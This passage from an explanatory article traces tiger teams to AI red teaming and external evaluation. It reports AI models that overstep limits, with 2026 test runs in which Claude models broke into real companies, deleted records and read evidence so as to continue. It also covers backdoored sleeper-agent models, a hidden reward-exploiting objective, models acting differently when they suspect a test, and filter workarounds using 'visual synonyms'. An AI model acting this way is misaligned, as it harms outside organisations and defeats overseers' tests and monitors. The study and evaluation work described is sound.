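Meanwhile, the name spread to groups that did not attack anything. The Jargon File records that it came to mean any official inspection team or special firefighting group. Between 1989 and 1992, the US Department of Energy, under James Watkins, sent tiger teams to 35 of its facilities to check whether they complied with environmental, safety and health rules. From October 1991, smaller teams made follow-up visits about the most pressing problems. Like Williams's engineers, these inspectors looked for faults, but they checked against existing rules, so they could miss hazards that the rules did not cover.

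The NASA Engineering and Safety Center uses the name "tiger team" for groups of engineers and scientists from several NASA centres who help projects with difficult technical problems. These groups are more like Kranz's team on Apollo 13 than the specialists Williams described.

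## How is the idea used to test AI systems?

AI developers seldom use the name "tiger team" for the people who attack their models, so any likeness to the older teams is in the work itself. Microsoft has an AI Red Team, Anthropic a Frontier Red Team and OpenAI a red-teaming network. Governments also use the term "red-teaming". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that the US president's 2023 executive order on AI mentions it eight times.

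AI red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model or product fail or behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. Some testers try to get a chatbot to produce dangerous instructions or abuse. Others give a model a task on a computer and watch for deception or break-ins. Many of these groups look for any bad behaviour they can provoke rather than playing a particular enemy, so they resemble Williams's 1964 specialists more than a military red team.

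### Expertise and freedom

Williams wanted people who knew how similar parts had failed before. With a general-purpose AI model, the experience testers need depends on the harm they are looking for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI has recruited outside experts since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. For the language model GPT-4, the company prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with false information and bias in pictures.

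Some outside testers got around DALL-E's block on sexual images by using "visual synonyms", words for harmless things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. Others, who tested GPT-4o's speech feature, found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice, a failure few people would have thought to put on a checklist.

Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no internal team can cover every language, region and specialism. In July 2026 the company announced an External Red Team Alliance, which includes a network of specialists who join Microsoft's own tests where it lacks expertise. Through the alliance, Microsoft also gives money to 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on what they study. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, a small sum for a research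 laboratory. The gift pays for research in general rather than for an attack on a Microsoft product.

In OpenAI's campaigns, staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know what the model may be able to do. Outside experts can then widen or narrow the list. If the aim is to discover new risks, the experts often get open-ended instructions. In a more structured campaign, the company sets the subjects, the imagined attackers and the format of the reports. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says that the company lets independent laboratories apply their own methods. But OpenAI decides which model they receive and when.

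Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, which Evan Hubinger began to lead in early 2024, has a broader target. It tries to show that the company's methods for making models safe will fail. Other staff run the tests that can oblige Anthropic to pause or add safeguards, and Hubinger's team checks whether those tests and the commitments to act on them are good enough. Its members criticise other people's work, as Williams wanted, but they work for the same company as the people they criticise.

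The team's first large project, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), produced a language-model version of the Multics trap door. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have seen this behaviour, and standard safety training did not remove it.

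### Access

Karger and Schell could read the Multics source code. A language model has nothing quite like it, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets by training. Testers who have the weights can examine the model's internal activity, but most outsiders can only send requests and read the answers.

The version testers receive also matters. An early model without safeguards shows what the system can do, but the finished product may behave quite differently. Testing the released product examines what users get, but by then any flaws have already reached them. The time allowed also varies. Some outside reviewers get no access before release, some get less than a week, and others get more than 20 working days.

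Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even a long evaluation of the finished model comes too late. Apollo, which tests models for deception, points to an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That problem arose well before the final version existed. The danger also depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo stands to gain from such arrangements, but its point about timing holds no matter who does the testing.

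In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced that staff from four organisations, including Apollo, would become embedded assessors. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), they can study some internal models and training processes, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI had not approved in advance contacted Apollo's assessors, the company would have to be involved before any substantive conversation.

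OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in, but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Von Arx's complaint about conversations is the most serious for this kind of search, because employees can tell outsiders where they have not looked.

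### A model with a hidden objective

When a team finds no flaw in an AI system, usually nobody can check that result, because nobody knows what flaws the system has. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by planting a flaw in a model and then asking teams to look for it.

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers as a stand-in for human approval. Reward models make mistakes, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. The researchers wrote fictional documents describing 52 such mistakes, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on the documents. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the 52. The model also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever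 it believed reward models would score highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

Four teams had three days to investigate. They didn't know the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They provoked odd behaviour, searched the training data for an explanation and found the documents about reward models. Some also used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into parts that people can often label, and found parts connected with reward models' mistakes.

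The fourth team could only converse with the model, and it did not find the hidden objective. On its own, the team's report would have been consistent with a model that had no hidden objective. Unlike the Air Force cases, the experiment produced a null result that others could show to be wrong.

It is weaker evidence on why the team failed, because only one team was in that position, and skill and luck could have mattered as much as access. In a follow-up study by people who already knew the answer, one useful technique was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to keep quiet was less effective. This requires a suitable interface but not the weights. The successful teams also had an advantage that testers might not have in real life, since their training data contained documents that spelled out the mistakes. If an objective arose by accident, the training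 data might contain no such documents.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a 1970s operating system, which responded in the same way to a tester and a thief, an AI model can pick up signs that it is in a test and may behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that signs of evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards success at tasks. Some models searched for the files that would grade them or reasoned about what the grader wanted. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, also describes experiments in which covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they induced it. These experiments are better evidence than the percentages, since they indicate that some models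 behaved well partly because they thought they were being tested.

Apollo Research warned in May 2026 that a model capable of deception could therefore look harmless in every test and act differently in use. It recommends letting outside evaluators examine the model's internals, where awareness of being tested might leave traces even if its answers show none. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers have to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave when it isn't. A second team running the same test would not help much, since the model could recognise the test again.

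### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its tests had themselves done harm. They were exercises in which a model has to obtain a piece of secret information from a target computer. The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake by those running the exercises had left the internet connected. In July, after a search of roughly 141,000 records of test runs, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems:

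- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to reach a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from earlier points, it usually carried on, so the stop may have been luck.

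Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed these runs in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. The runs contained a fourth intrusion, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Because it found the known cases again, it is stronger evidence than the first search that no equally serious incidents were missed, at least among intrusions of a similar kind.

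At first Anthropic thought the incidents were mainly operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It later decided that it had accepted those statements too readily. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the attack. Clearer evidence that the system was real did little to change Mythos 5's behaviour until the proof was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. One of the company's newer monitors would have missed the incident because it also accepted the model's written reasoning.

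Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included an exercise that gave conflicting signs of whether it was real and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. The company has since built such an exercise. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so their results are weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

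OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Thorsten Holz credits the laboratories for reporting them, but observes that nobody outside could have discovered or verified what had happened. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which may also read records from outside the period of the incidents.

### Independence

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessors can bring independent methods and fresh perspectives, but should add to a company's internal work rather than replace it. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* argues more broadly for using outsiders. Internal teams have more expertise and deeper access, but opening the work to anyone brings in doctors, lawyers, journalists and people from many more countries.

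Outside evaluators still depend on companies for access. For a May 2026 report on the risks from AI agents inside AI companies, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no editorial control over the report, so METR was free to draw unwelcome conclusions. But they could decide which confidential evidence METR made public, so it could not always show readers the evidence for its conclusions.

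Such reports can still draw attention to a danger. In November 2026 METR published one on how Anthropic was using AI to develop its models faster. According to NPR, the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models on its own.

In a September NPR report, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) found doubts about both the science of outside evaluation and the independence of evaluators. Some critics think evaluators depend too much on the AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that others have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long supported work on AI risk.

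Companies also control what their employees may tell an evaluator. OpenAI says its embedded assessors can obtain statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the intrusions allows employees to share confidential information, but limits the investigation to eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

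### The charge of security theatre

In 2024 Feffer and colleagues examined six published cases of AI red teaming and found little consistency in their purpose, who took part or what happened to the results. Only half of the accounts included examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found. Members of the public working against a time limit often kept attacking the same weak spot because it was easy, and may have left harder areas untested. The researchers accepted that red teaming could be valuable, but said that presenting it as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures people.

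CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the same confusion after a workshop in December 2024. When a company promises to red-team a model for safety, people tend to think the model will be safe. CSET suggested attacking versions with and without safeguards to measure what the safeguards achieved. It also suggested testing whole products instead of models on their own.

As a remedy, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) proposed in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams adopt the methods of cybersecurity red teams. Sinha and Feffer had also worked on the earlier critique. The proposal drew on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. None of the AI papers reported an initial planning stage or a scan of the wider system, and none of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. Real attackers target the weakest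 part of a system, whether or not it is an AI component.

Sinha and colleagues particularly recommended formal rules of engagement, which set out in advance what a team may attack. Anthropic's incidents support this advice, because none of the prompts in those exercises specified which systems were in scope. Sinha and colleagues were less far-sighted about misaligned models, which they said appeared to pose very little risk at the time.

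Opponents of the merger argue that AI differs too much from ordinary software and that borrowed rules would hold the field back. One real difference is that programmers can often fix a conventional security hole with a small change to the code, while many known weaknesses in AI models have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity has already faced flaws that engineers could not remove, in processors and in the internet's routing system. In such cases, engineers block the attacks they know about and add further layers of protection around the flaw.
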